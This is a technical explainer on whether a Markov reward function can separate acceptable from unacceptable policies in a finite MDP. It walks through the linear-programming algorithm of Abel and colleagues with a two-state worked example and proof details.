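# Deciding whether a Markov reward can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies

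## What exactly is being decided?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Some tasks already have such a number, such as the score in a game, but for most others a person has to write the rule that produces it, with some behaviour in mind. Whether any rule of the usual form can pick out that behaviour is a mathematical question, and it has a definite answer in a world with finitely many states. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure that finds the answer with a linear program.

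A linear program is the problem of finding real numbers that maximize a linear expression while satisfying a finite list of linear equations and inequalities. Algorithms such as Narendra Karmarkar's, published in 1984, solve any linear program in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size.

### Environments, policies and rewards

Here, an environment is a finite Markov decision process without a reward. It has five parts: a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, a transition function $T$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a start state $s_0$. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action, and $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means.

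A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so an agent that follows it takes the same action every time it returns to a state. There are $|A|^{|S|}$ such policies, a number that grows exponentially with the number of states. Abel and colleagues run one of their experiments on a textbook grid of four columns and three rows, with one wall and two cells that end the episode. The agent chooses among four moves in each of the remaining nine cells, so there are $4^9 = 262{,}144$ ways to assign moves to them.

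A Markov reward assigns a number $R(s,a)$ to each pair of a state and an action. It can reward an agent for turning left at a junction, but it cannot make that reward depend on whether the agent also turned left at the previous junction unless the state records the previous turn. The definition also allows a reward to depend on the next state. In a single known environment this dependence is unnecessary, because averaging the reward over the possible next states gives a reward on state-action pairs that leaves every policy's value unchanged.

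Abel and colleagues give three reasons for leaving out rewards that depend on the whole history. First, several sciences already treat reward as a measure of the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the price of a solar panel. Second, the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that it is doubtful an agent could learn from a history-based reward. Third, Markov rewards are standard in reinforcement learning, so it is useful to know where they fail.

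To compare policies one needs a single score for each. The start-state value of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects from the start state:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes immediately, 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. An agent that received 1 at every step forever would have a value of 10. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) restates the standard result that some deterministic policy always attains the highest value any policy can reach, including policies that use randomness or memory. A learner that aims only to maximise reward can therefore use a deterministic policy without reducing its value.

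### A world with two states

The smallest environment in which the problem becomes interesting has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent starts in $s_0$, and both actions always move it to the other state. It therefore alternates between the two states forever, and it can choose only which action to take in each.

That leaves four policies. The policy $\pi_{ij}$ takes $a_i$ in $s_0$ and $a_j$ in $s_1$. So $\pi_{11}$ always takes $a_1$ and $\pi_{22}$ always takes $a_2$, while $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ each take one action in $s_0$ and the other in $s_1$.

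Suppose the reward is 1 for taking $a_1$ in $s_0$ and 0 otherwise. The agent is in $s_0$ at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{12}$ both collect $1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + \dots = 1/0.19 \approx 5.26$, and the other two policies collect nothing. If the reward is instead 1 for taking $a_1$ in either state, taking $a_1$ on every visit to $s_1$ adds $0.9/0.19 \approx 4.74$.

| Policy | Value if only $a_1$ in $s_0$ pays 1 | Value if $a_1$ pays 1 in both states |
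|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{11}$ | 5.26 | 10 |
| $\pi_{12}$ | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| $\pi_{21}$ | 0 | 4.74 |
| $\pi_{22}$ | 0 | 0 |

In this world, a reward that depends only on the state could not separate the policies, because all four pass through the same states at the same times and would earn the same return.

### Alice, Bob and the reward hypothesis

Abel and colleagues frame their study as a thought experiment in which Alice, the designer, has a task in mind and Bob, the learner, maximises whatever reward he receives. The paper separates the question of what a task is from the question of which signal can convey it to Bob. Reward is an answer only to the second. Alice may know the environment in complete detail and think about her task in terms Bob cannot represent, but she still has to convey it to him in numbers.

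Two members of the original team, Abel and Ho (2026), have since compared this to the difference between form and meaning in language in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. On their account, a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. It gets its meaning from the ranking of policies that the whole reward function produces, and two quite different reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking.

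This question is motivated by the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that what people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Much of the field works as if this were true, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts it as one of the three dogmas. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, reject it because several natural classes of task, including risk-averse ones, have no scalar Markov reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which conditions a set of preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) remarks, much depends on how one interprets "goals and purposes".

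Abel and colleagues made part of the hypothesis checkable by fixing that meaning. In their simplest version, Alice's task is a non-empty list of deterministic policies that she finds acceptable, called a SOAP ("set of acceptable policies"). A DeepMind blog post, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), gives an example. Alice wants a robot to go all the way round a block in a grid, in either direction, so her list has two policies, clockwise and counterclockwise. Whether the robot should move up from a given cell depends on which way round it has been going. A Markov reward cannot depend on that, so no Markov reward puts these two policies above all the others.

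### The problem, stated exactly

The input is an environment $E=(S,A,T,\gamma,s_0)$ together with an acceptable set $\Pi_G$. The output is a reward function $R$ such that

$$V^{\pi_g}(s_0) > V^{\pi_b}(s_0)\quad\text{for every }\pi_g\in\Pi_G\text{ and every deterministic }\pi_b\notin\Pi_G,$$

or the symbol $\bot$ if no such function exists.

Alice lists only the good policies. All the others count as bad, which creates the computational difficulty. If she lists two policies for the textbook grid, the condition above requires $2 \times 262{,}142$ comparisons. Abel and colleagues claim a running time polynomial in the size of the environment and the length of Alice's list, so their procedure cannot write out every comparison. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) studies a looser version in which the designer names some good policies and some bad ones and leaves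 the rest unjudged.

The displayed condition allows acceptable policies to differ in value among themselves. Abel and colleagues call this range realisation. They also define a stricter condition, equal realisation, in which all acceptable policies share the highest value and every other policy has a lower one. The phrase "every acceptable policy strictly beats every other policy" describes range realisation if "other" means "not in the acceptable set". In the two-state world, suppose the acceptable set is $\{\pi_{11},\pi_{12}\}$, the two policies that take $a_1$ in $s_0$. The reward in the first column of the table realises this set in the equal sense, since both policies get 5.26 and the others get 0. The reward in the second column realises it only in the range sense, because the acceptable policies' values, 10 and 5.26, differ but both exceed 4.74, the highest value among the other policies.

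Every equal realisation is also a range realisation, but some acceptable sets have only a range realisation. Papers differ in which condition they use. The 2021 paper treats the equal condition as canonical, and Miura's basic definition likewise requires every good policy to be optimal. Five years later, Abel and Ho explain the idea using only the range condition.

Range realisation requires the reward to rank every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. If Alice only needed a perfectly maximising Bob to end up with some policy on her list, a suitable reward would always exist. She could pick one acceptable policy and, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) suggests, give a reward of $+1$ whenever Bob takes its action and $-1$ whenever he does not. That policy would then be optimal. But the same reward may well place another acceptable policy below an unacceptable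 one, and a Bob who falls slightly short of the optimum could end up with an unacceptable policy. Abel and colleagues similarly object to defining a task by its optimal policy, because in the textbook grid that definition does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that idles harmlessly at the start.

An answer of $\bot$ means that no function from state-action pairs to real numbers separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, for the given environment and list. It rules out all of the infinitely many candidates, which is a stronger result than a search failing to find one. A reward with access to the history might still work, as might a Markov reward if the states recorded more of the past. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* by Abel, Dabney and colleagues therefore suggests using the procedure to detect when the chosen states carry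 too little information for the task.

The 2021 theorem accordingly shows that some pairs of an environment and a task have no Markov reward that works. Abel and Ho informally restate it as a stronger claim, that every finite environment has some acceptable set that no Markov reward can realise. Taken literally, this is false. In an environment with a single state, a policy is just a choice of action, so a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest realises any acceptable set.

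The same paper also considers two richer kinds of task. A policy ordering is a partial order on policies. Alice can use it to rank some policies as great, some as good and some as bad, and leave the rest unranked. An acceptable set under equal realisation is a policy ordering with just two ranks. A trajectory ordering is a partial order on sequences of state-action pairs of some fixed length, and the discounted sums of reward along those sequences must respect that order.

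### What the problem takes for granted

The environment is finite, and Alice knows all of it, including the transition probabilities. In the formal problem, the discount factor is part of the environment and is fixed before she starts, although in the story of Alice and Bob she might get to choose it along with the reward. Rewards are deterministic as well as Markov. Alice judges only deterministic policies, so a policy that chooses its action at random in some state is neither acceptable nor unacceptable.

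In practice, reward defines what the agent should end up doing, and it can also provide "bread crumbs" that help the agent get there in reasonable time. Abel and colleagues study only the first use, so the problem doesn't cover whether Bob would ever learn a good policy from the reward he gets. A reward that separates good policies from bad ones by a tiny margin counts as a full success, even if a real learning algorithm would take a very long time to detect the difference.

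The last assumption is that value at the start state is the right thing to compare. The paper's reason for it is simplicity, and the authors consider two alternatives. One is to average the value over a distribution $\mu$ of possible starting states. This turns out to be the same problem in disguise. Add a new start state $z$ from which every action leads to state $s$ with probability $\mu(s)$. The value of a policy that takes action $a$ in $z$ is then

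$$R(z,a)+\gamma\sum_{s}\mu(s)V^{\pi}(s).$$

If the reward in $z$ is zero, this is the old average multiplied by $\gamma$, which changes no comparison because $\gamma$ is positive. Conversely, under any reward that works in the enlarged environment, the first term cancels when two policies choose the same action in $z$, leaving a comparison of their averages. Alice only has to list each acceptable policy once for every action available in $z$.

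The other alternative is to require that good policies beat bad ones from every state. Any task that fails at the start state also fails this requirement, since the start state is one of the states, and a task that passes at the start state can still fail it. Abel and colleagues set the requirement aside as more complicated, and remark only that many tasks that fail at the start state also fail under it.

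If two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, they have the same start-state value under every reward. Oddly, an acceptable set that contains only one of them therefore gets the answer $\bot$, even though Bob's behavior would not distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues regard such a preference as defective from the outset because it ranks one policy above another with identical outcomes, and Miura excludes such sets as inconsistent. The problem does not arise in the two-state world because the agent visits both states under every policy.

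## How does the linear program find a reward?

In the design problem, Alice knows everything except the reward. For a fixed policy in a fixed environment, the start-state value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards $R(s,a)$. The weights can be complicated functions of the policy and the transition probabilities, but they do not depend on the reward, so Alice can compute them before choosing one. Abel and colleagues build their linear program on these weights.

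### Visitation vectors

The visitation vector $\rho^{\pi}$ of a policy $\pi$ has one entry for each state-action pair. The entry is the expected discounted number of times that the pair occurs when the agent follows $\pi$ from the start state. If $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that this agent is in $s$ and takes $a$ at step $t$, then

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a)=p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^{2}\,p_2(s,a)+\dots$$

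Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, call the same object an occupancy measure. Each entry equals the undiscounted expected number of times the agent would take $a$ in $s$ if the process stopped after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The entries of every visitation vector add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the average number of steps before the process stops. With $\gamma=0.9$, this is 10 steps.

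The value formula follows by regrouping a sum. The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum over all pairs of the probability that the pair occurs at step $t$, times its reward. So

$$V^{\pi}(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\sum_{s,a}p_t(s,a)\,R(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,\rho^{\pi}(s,a)=R\cdot\rho^{\pi}.$$

The second step swaps the order of summation, which is valid because there are finitely many rewards and $\gamma<1$ makes the series converge absolutely. The last expression is a dot product in which $R$ is also a vector, with one entry per state-action pair.

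The definition of $\rho^{\pi}$ contains an infinite sum, but a finite system of equations gives the same answer. Write $d(s)$ for the total weight of state $s$, summed over actions. An agent can be in a state either because it started there or because it has just arrived from somewhere else, so

$$d(s')=\mathbf{1}[s'=s_0]+\gamma\sum_{s}d(s)\,T(s'\mid s,\pi(s)),$$

where the first term is 1 for the start state and 0 for every other state. Syed and colleagues use a version of these equations that also allows randomised policies, under the name "Bellman flow constraints". There are $|S|$ equations in $|S|$ unknowns, and they have exactly one solution because $\gamma<1$. Gaussian elimination finds it in roughly $|S|^3$ arithmetic steps. A deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, so its visitation vector has $d(s)$ in the entry for $(s,\pi(s))$ and zeros in the entries for the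 other actions.

In the two-state world, the equations are

$$d(s_0)=1+0.9\,d(s_1),\qquad d(s_1)=0.9\,d(s_0).$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $d(s_0)=1/(1-0.81)=100/19\approx 5.263$, so $d(s_1)=90/19\approx 4.737$. The start state gets more weight because the agent reaches the other state one step later. In each state, both actions lead to the same next state, so all four policies share these weights and differ only in which action receives each state's weight.

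| Policy | $(s_0,a_1)$ | $(s_0,a_2)$ | $(s_1,a_1)$ | $(s_1,a_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{11}$ | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 | 0 |
| $\pi_{12}$ | 5.263 | 0 | 0 | 4.737 |
| $\pi_{21}$ | 0 | 5.263 | 4.737 | 0 |
| $\pi_{22}$ | 0 | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 |

The reward that gives 1 for $a_1$ in either state is the vector $(1,0,1,0)$. Its dot products with the first and third rows are 10 and 4.737, which are the values of $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{21}$ under that reward in the earlier table.

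In most environments, which are less regular, the policy also changes the state weights. Suppose that $a_1$ fails in $s_0$ with probability 0.2, leaving the agent in $s_0$. For a policy that takes $a_1$ there, the equations become $d(s_0)=1+0.18\,d(s_0)+0.9\,d(s_1)$ and $d(s_1)=0.72\,d(s_0)$, which give $d(s_0)=5.814$ and $d(s_1)=4.186$. A policy that takes $a_2$ in $s_0$ keeps the old weights. So changing the action in one state changes how much the rewards in other states count.

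### From a comparison to an inequality

With the visitation vectors in hand, "$\pi_g$ has a higher start-state value than $\pi_b$" turns into

$$R\cdot(\rho^{\pi_g}-\rho^{\pi_b})>0.$$

The difference in parentheses is a list of known constants, so this is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. For $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{12}$ the difference is $(0,0,4.737,-4.737)$, so $4.737\,[R(s_1,a_1)-R(s_1,a_2)]$ must be positive. This means the reward for $a_1$ in $s_1$ must be higher than the reward for $a_2$ there.

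A linear program can only contain equations and non-strict inequalities, so it cannot use the strict sign $>$. Replacing $>$ with $\geq$ allows rewards that fail to separate the policies. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the Indian Institute of Science, the lecturer writes down the non-strict inequalities that would make one chosen policy optimal, and asks the class for an obvious reward that satisfies them all. A reward of zero everywhere does, but it gives every policy a value of zero, so no policy is better than any other.

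Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in the *Appendix* to the 2021 paper, get around this by requiring the better policy to win by at least some positive amount $\epsilon$, here called the margin:

$$R\cdot\rho^{\pi_g}\;\geq\;R\cdot\rho^{\pi_b}+\epsilon.$$

The zero reward violates this constraint whenever $\epsilon$ is positive. The constraint remains linear if $\epsilon$ is an unknown, so the program can solve for the reward and the margin together.

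### Algorithm 1, line by line

The 2021 paper prints pseudocode for the equal condition, under which all acceptable policies tie.

The first line computes the fringe, the set of unlisted policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. A programmer can change each acceptable policy's action in one state at a time to each of the alternatives, and keep every result that is not on Alice's list. The linear program uses the fringe instead of all the unlisted policies because any reward that puts the fringe below the acceptable policies also puts the remaining unlisted policies below them.

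Lines 2 to 5 compute a visitation vector for each acceptable policy and each fringe policy. No other lines use the transition probabilities directly.

Lines 6 to 8 create the equality constraints. The algorithm picks one acceptable policy as a reference, which it labels $\pi_{g,0}$, and requires every acceptable policy $\pi_{g,i}$ to have the same value:

$$R\cdot\rho_{g,0}=R\cdot\rho_{g,i}.$$

Lines 9 to 11 create one inequality for each fringe policy $\pi_{f,j}$:

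$$R\cdot\rho_{f,j}+\epsilon\leq R\cdot\rho_{g,0}.$$

Only the reference policy appears on the right side of the inequalities. The other acceptable policies don't need their own inequalities, because the equalities give them the same value as the reference. For the same reason, any acceptable policy can serve as the reference.

Line 12 uses a linear-programming solver to maximize the margin $\epsilon$ subject to these constraints. The last two lines return the reward if the maximum margin is positive and $\bot$ otherwise.

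The set $\{\pi_{11},\pi_{12}\}$ illustrates both kinds of constraint. Its fringe is $\{\pi_{21},\pi_{22}\}$. The equality between $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{12}$ reduces to $R(s_1,a_1)=R(s_1,a_2)$. Both inequalities then reduce to $\epsilon\leq 5.263\,[R(s_0,a_1)-R(s_0,a_2)]$. Any reward that is equal for both actions in $s_1$ and higher for $a_1$ than for $a_2$ in $s_0$ therefore works.

The linear program stays small because an acceptable policy has only $|S|(|A|-1)$ neighbours that differ from it in one state, so the fringe has at most $|S|(|A|-1)|\Pi_G|$ members. Abel and colleagues state the bound as $|A||\Pi_G|$, which is too low because it omits the number of states. A single policy in the textbook grid already has $9\times 3=27$ neighbours, but their bound gives 4. The corrected bound is still polynomial, so their conclusion still holds. If Alice lists two policies for that grid, Algorithm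 1 needs one equality and at most 54 inequalities, in 36 unknown rewards and one unknown margin. The original condition, written out in full, has over half a million comparisons.

### The range version

Abel and colleagues print the algorithm for the equal condition, but the proof they attach to it concerns the range condition, which lets acceptable policies differ in value. The program in that proof drops the equalities. No acceptable policy can stand in for the others any more, so each one needs its own comparison with each fringe policy:

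$$R\cdot\rho_{f}+\epsilon\leq R\cdot\rho_{g}\qquad\text{for every }\pi_g\in\Pi_G\text{ and every }\pi_f\text{ in the fringe.}$$

For $\{\pi_{11},\pi_{12}\}$ this gives four inequalities. The reward that assigns 1 to $a_1$ in both states satisfies them with a margin of up to 0.526. This reward realises the set only in the range sense.

The number of inequalities now grows with the square of the length of Alice's list. One extra unknown avoids this. Let $c$ be a threshold, and require

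$$R\cdot\rho_g\geq c\quad\text{for every acceptable }\pi_g,\qquad R\cdot\rho_f+\epsilon\leq c\quad\text{for every fringe }\pi_f.$$

Together these imply all the pairwise inequalities. Conversely, if the pairwise inequalities hold, $c$ can be the lowest value among the acceptable policies. With a hundred acceptable policies in the textbook grid, the direct program can have 270,000 inequalities and the threshold program at most 2,800. Miura uses such a threshold to define acceptability, so a policy is acceptable if its value is at least $c$.

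### Running the program on $\{\pi_{11}\}$

Suppose Alice accepts only $\pi_{11}$, the policy that always takes $a_1$. With a single acceptable policy there are no ties to enforce, and the equal and range programs coincide. The fringe consists of $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$. The fourth policy, $\pi_{22}$, differs from $\pi_{11}$ in both states and appears nowhere in the program. Subtracting rows of the table of visitation vectors gives the two constraints:

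$$\epsilon\leq 4.737\,[R(s_1,a_1)-R(s_1,a_2)]\qquad\text{(to beat }\pi_{12}),$$
$$\epsilon\leq 5.263\,[R(s_0,a_1)-R(s_0,a_2)]\qquad\text{(to beat }\pi_{21}).$$

With a reward of 1 for $a_1$ and $-1$ for $a_2$ in both states, the margin can be as large as 9.474. Multiplying these rewards by 100 raises that limit to 947.4. The constraints don't limit the size of the rewards, so there is no largest margin.

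The printed pseudocode sets no upper bound on the reward or the margin, and this affects every acceptable set. If a reward $R$ and a margin $\epsilon$ satisfy the constraints, then $kR$ and $k\epsilon$ satisfy them for any positive $k$. Whenever a suitable reward exists, the margin can therefore grow without limit, and a solver reports that the program is unbounded instead of returning a solution. When no suitable reward exists, the best margin is zero. The final test checks for a finite positive optimum, which the printed program never has. Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on many random acceptable sets, so their code presumably contained a bound that the pseudocode omits. Their proof that some sets are realisable only in the range sense does assume a maximum reward.

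The simplest way to bound the margin is to add the constraint $-1\leq R(s,a)\leq 1$ for every state-action pair. No value can then exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ in size, so no gap between two values can exceed $2/(1-\gamma)$. The constraint doesn't change whether a separating reward exists, because Alice can divide any such reward by its largest absolute value, and the result fits within the bounds and still separates the policies.

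The rewards need both an upper and a lower bound. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) on an older program with the same defect add only an upper bound, $R(s)\leq R_{\max}$, which is not enough by itself. Adding a constant to every reward changes all policy values by the same amount, so one could multiply the rewards by a million, subtract a large constant to bring them back under the bound, and keep the enlarged gaps between policy values.

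With rewards between $-1$ and 1, each difference in square brackets is at most 2. The first constraint caps the margin at $2\times 4.737=9.474$ and the second at 10.526, so the best margin is 9.474, or exactly $180/19$. The comparison in $s_1$ sets the limit because $s_1$ carries less discounted weight. One optimal reward pays 1 for $a_1$ and $-1$ for $a_2$ in both states, with these results:

| Policy | Value | Distance below $\pi_{11}$ |
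|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{11}$ | 10 | |
| $\pi_{12}$ | 0.526 | 9.474 |
| $\pi_{21}$ | $-0.526$ | 10.526 |
| $\pi_{22}$ | $-10$ | 20 |

The policy $\pi_{22}$, which does not appear in the program's constraints, comes last. Adding the two constraints shows why. Their right-hand sides sum to the gap between $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$, so $\pi_{22}$ must fall below $\pi_{11}$ by at least twice the margin. The sum equals this gap only because actions in this environment do not affect where the agent goes, so other environments need a different argument.

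The optimal reward isn't unique. The rewards in $s_1$ have to be 1 and $-1$, but in $s_0$ any difference of at least 1.8 gives the same margin, because $5.263\times 1.8=9.474$. A solver may return any of these rewards. The choice doesn't affect the answer to the yes-or-no question, but it changes how far behind the other policies fall.

Alice can also avoid maximisation by setting $\epsilon=1$, leaving the rewards unbounded, and checking only whether any reward satisfies the constraints. If some reward separates the policies by a margin of 0.003, dividing it by 0.003 raises the margin to 1, so this test also gives the right answer. To keep the numbers reasonable, she can choose a solution whose largest absolute reward is as small as possible. For $\{\pi_{11}\}$ this minimum is $1/9.474\approx 0.106$. Multiplying that solution by 9.474 gives an optimal solution of the bounded program, so the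 two repairs have the same optimal solutions up to scale.

The case where Alice accepts every policy needs separate treatment. The fringe is then empty and $\epsilon$ appears in no constraint, so even the bounded program has no largest margin. The zero reward is a correct answer here, because there is no unacceptable policy that the acceptable ones must outperform.

### Reading the answer from a computer

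When no reward works, the constraints of the repaired program with $\epsilon$ fixed at 1 contradict each other, and the solver reports that the program is infeasible. The bounded program is always feasible, because the zero reward with a zero margin satisfies its constraints, so when no reward works its optimal margin is exactly zero. A zero optimum also proves that no reward works, because any reward that did could be rescaled to fit within the bounds and would have a positive margin.

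Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so they round their calculations and accept small violations of the constraints, often up to about $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-7}$. If the true optimum is zero, a solver may return $3\times10^{-10}$, which passes the test $\epsilon>0$ even though the reward doesn't separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. The code should therefore compare the margin $\epsilon$ with a small tolerance instead of zero. The equalities in Algorithm 1 also hold only up to rounding, so acceptable policies that should tie may differ slightly in the computed solution.

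A tolerance can also make the program reject a task that a reward can express. Suppose Alice cares what the agent does in a room that it cannot reach in fewer than 200 steps, and the discount factor is 0.9. Two policies that differ only in that room collect identical rewards for the first 200 steps, so with rewards between $-1$ and 1, their values differ by at most $20\times 0.9^{200}\approx 1.4\times10^{-8}$. If one policy is acceptable and the other is not, the best margin is no larger than this, and a test with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ returns $\bot$ even when a suitable reward exists. Fixing the margin at 1 does not solve this, because some rewards would then have to exceed 70 million in size.

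When the margin is this close to zero, exact arithmetic gives a reliable answer. If the transition probabilities and the discount factor are fractions, then the entries of the visitation vectors, such as $100/19$ and $90/19$ above, are fractions too, and an exact solver can work with them directly. A positive answer is easy to check by recomputing the exact values of the acceptable and fringe policies under the returned reward and confirming that the required inequalities hold.

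### Earlier linear programs

Linear programs had been used for related problems for two decades. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), starts from a policy that an agent already follows and looks for a reward that would make it optimal. The zero reward always qualifies, so a solution always exists, and the difficulty is choosing among too many. Ng and Russell use a linear program to choose the reward that most separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Syed and colleagues solve for a policy's visitation vector rather than the reward. They treat the reward as an unknown mixture of given functions and find a new policy that does at least as well as an expert under every possible mixture, up to the error in estimating the expert's performance. Alice's problem shares the algebra of both, but the reward must make the policies on her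 list strictly better than every policy she left off, so the answer can be "no".

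## Why is it enough to check policies that differ in one state?

The number of policies grows too fast with the number of states for Alice to compare them all. With three actions, an environment with 4 states has 81 policies and one with 40 states has about $1.2\times10^{19}$. A computer that checked a billion policies per second would need more than 380 years to check all of those. The linear program checks only the fringe, and in the 40-state environment only 80 policies differ from a given acceptable policy in exactly one state.

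This shortcut depends on a claim that Abel and colleagues prove in their appendix. If a reward gives every acceptable policy a strictly higher start-state value than every fringe policy, then every acceptable policy also has a strictly higher start-state value than every other unacceptable policy.

For $\pi_{22}$ in the two-state world, the claim followed from adding two constraints. This stops working once actions affect where the agent goes. Suppose $a_1$ fails in $s_0$ with probability 0.2, and the reward in both states is 1 for $a_1$ and $-1$ for $a_2$. Then $\pi_{11}$ beats $\pi_{12}$ by 8.37 and $\pi_{21}$ by 10.53. These gaps add up to 18.90, but $\pi_{11}$ beats $\pi_{22}$ by 20. A general proof instead has to follow chains of policies that change the action in one state at a time.

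### What one change does to a policy's value

Suppose an agent follows a policy $\pi$, but takes action $a$ in state $s$ once before going back to $\pi$. Goenka, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Upper Bounds for All and Max-gain Policy Iteration Algorithms on Deterministic MDPs*, call the resulting change in value the gain of $a$:

$$g^{\pi}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')-V^{\pi}(s).$$

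Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of $\pi$ for an agent that starts in $s$.

If an action is better than the current one for a single visit, it is also better to take it on every visit. To see this, let the agent follow a new policy $\pi'$ for $n$ steps and $\pi$ afterwards. Following $\pi'$ for one more step changes the value by $\gamma^n$ times the expected gain of the action that $\pi'$ takes at that step. Adding up these changes over all $n$ gives

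$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)=\sum_{s}d^{\pi'}(s)\,g^{\pi}(s,\pi'(s)),$$

where $d^{\pi'}(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits that $\pi'$ makes to $s$. The gain is zero wherever the two policies agree, so if they differ in one state, the sum has a single term. In the original two-state world with rewards of 1 and $-1$, switching $\pi_{12}$ to $a_1$ in $s_1$ has a gain of 2. The weight of $s_1$ is 4.737, so the start-state value rises by 9.474, from 0.526 to 10.

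The formula holds for any other starting state too, if the visits are counted from there. It gives two standard facts, which Mansour and Singh (2013), in *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, use to analyse an algorithm that keeps improving a policy until no action has a positive gain:

- A one-state change with a positive gain doesn't lower the value of any state, because the weights are never negative. It strictly raises the value of the changed state, whose weight is at least 1 for an agent that starts there.
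- If no action has a positive gain in any state, then every term of the sum is zero or negative for every alternative policy, so no policy does better from any state. A policy that is not optimal from every state therefore has at least one improving one-state change.

The start-state value may stay the same after such a change. Goenka and colleagues guarantee a strict increase only in the states where the action changed, and the agent may never reach those states from $s_0$. The proof below therefore uses only the fact that the start-state value does not fall.

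Policies that differ in only one state are easy to compare because, as Mansour and Singh show, one of them is at least as good as the other from every state. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends this to policies that randomise. Among policies that agree on all but one state, the values of all states rise or fall together. If two policies differ in two states, each can be better from a different state.

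### From the fringe to every unacceptable policy

Let $R$ be a reward under which every acceptable policy beats every fringe policy. Call a sequence of policies an improving path if each policy differs from the previous one in one state and the change has a positive gain. The sum of the state values rises at every step, so the path never returns to an earlier policy. There are finitely many policies, so a path extended as far as possible ends in a policy that is optimal from every state.

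Suppose such a path starts at an acceptable policy and later leaves the acceptable set. The first policy outside the set differs in one state from the acceptable policy before it, so it is on the fringe. By assumption, it has a lower start-state value than that acceptable policy. This is a contradiction, because the start-state value never falls along an improving path. The path therefore stays in the set and ends in an acceptable policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal from every state.

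Now take any unacceptable policy $\pi_b$ and follow an improving path from it. If the path ends at $\pi^*$, it has to enter the acceptable set somewhere. The last policy before it enters, $\pi_f$, is on the fringe. For every acceptable policy $\pi_g$, this gives

$$V^{\pi_b}(s_0)\;\leq\;V^{\pi_f}(s_0)\;<\;V^{\pi_g}(s_0).$$

In the two-state world with $\pi_{11}$ as the only acceptable policy, one improving path from $\pi_{22}$ goes through $\pi_{12}$, with values $-10$, 0.526 and 10. The other goes through $\pi_{21}$, with values $-10$, $-0.526$ and 10.

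By the same chain of inequalities, if acceptable policies each beat the fringe by at least $\epsilon$, they each beat every other unacceptable policy by at least $\epsilon$ too. The margin the program reports therefore holds against all unacceptable policies, including those absent from its constraints.

### When several policies are optimal

The argument so far assumes that the path from $\pi_b$ ends at $\pi^*$. An improving path ends at some optimal policy, but there may be several, and Abel and colleagues don't address this in their proof. They pick one optimal policy and assume that improving steps lead to it from any policy. The assumption fails most clearly if $\pi_b$ is itself optimal from every state, because then there are no improving steps.

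To close the gap, we must show that every policy that is optimal from every state is acceptable. *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) proves that a deterministic policy is optimal from every state exactly when it takes an optimal action in every state. An optimal action maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted optimal value of what follows. This condition applies to each state separately, so a policy that copies one optimal policy in some states and another in the rest is optimal too.

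Let $\pi'$ be any other policy that is optimal from every state. Changing $\pi^*$ into $\pi'$ one state at a time produces only optimal policies, so they all have the same start-state value. If $\pi'$ were unacceptable, the first unacceptable policy in this sequence would be on the fringe and would tie with $\pi^*$, which the fringe constraints forbid. So $\pi'$ is acceptable. Every improving path from an unacceptable policy therefore ends in the acceptable set, which completes the proof.

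This step also works when policies are scored by long-run average reward instead of discounted reward, provided that every policy eventually settles into a single group of states. *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* proves that combinations of optimal policies stay optimal in that case.

It matters that the policies are optimal from every state, not only from the start state. Suppose the agent first chooses between two rooms, each with a button worth 1. One policy goes left and would press only the left button, while another goes right and would press only the right button. Both are optimal from the start. A policy that goes left like the first and ignores the left button like the second earns nothing. The proof avoids this problem because improving paths first fix the policy's behaviour in the room it doesn't visit, without lowering the start-state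 value.

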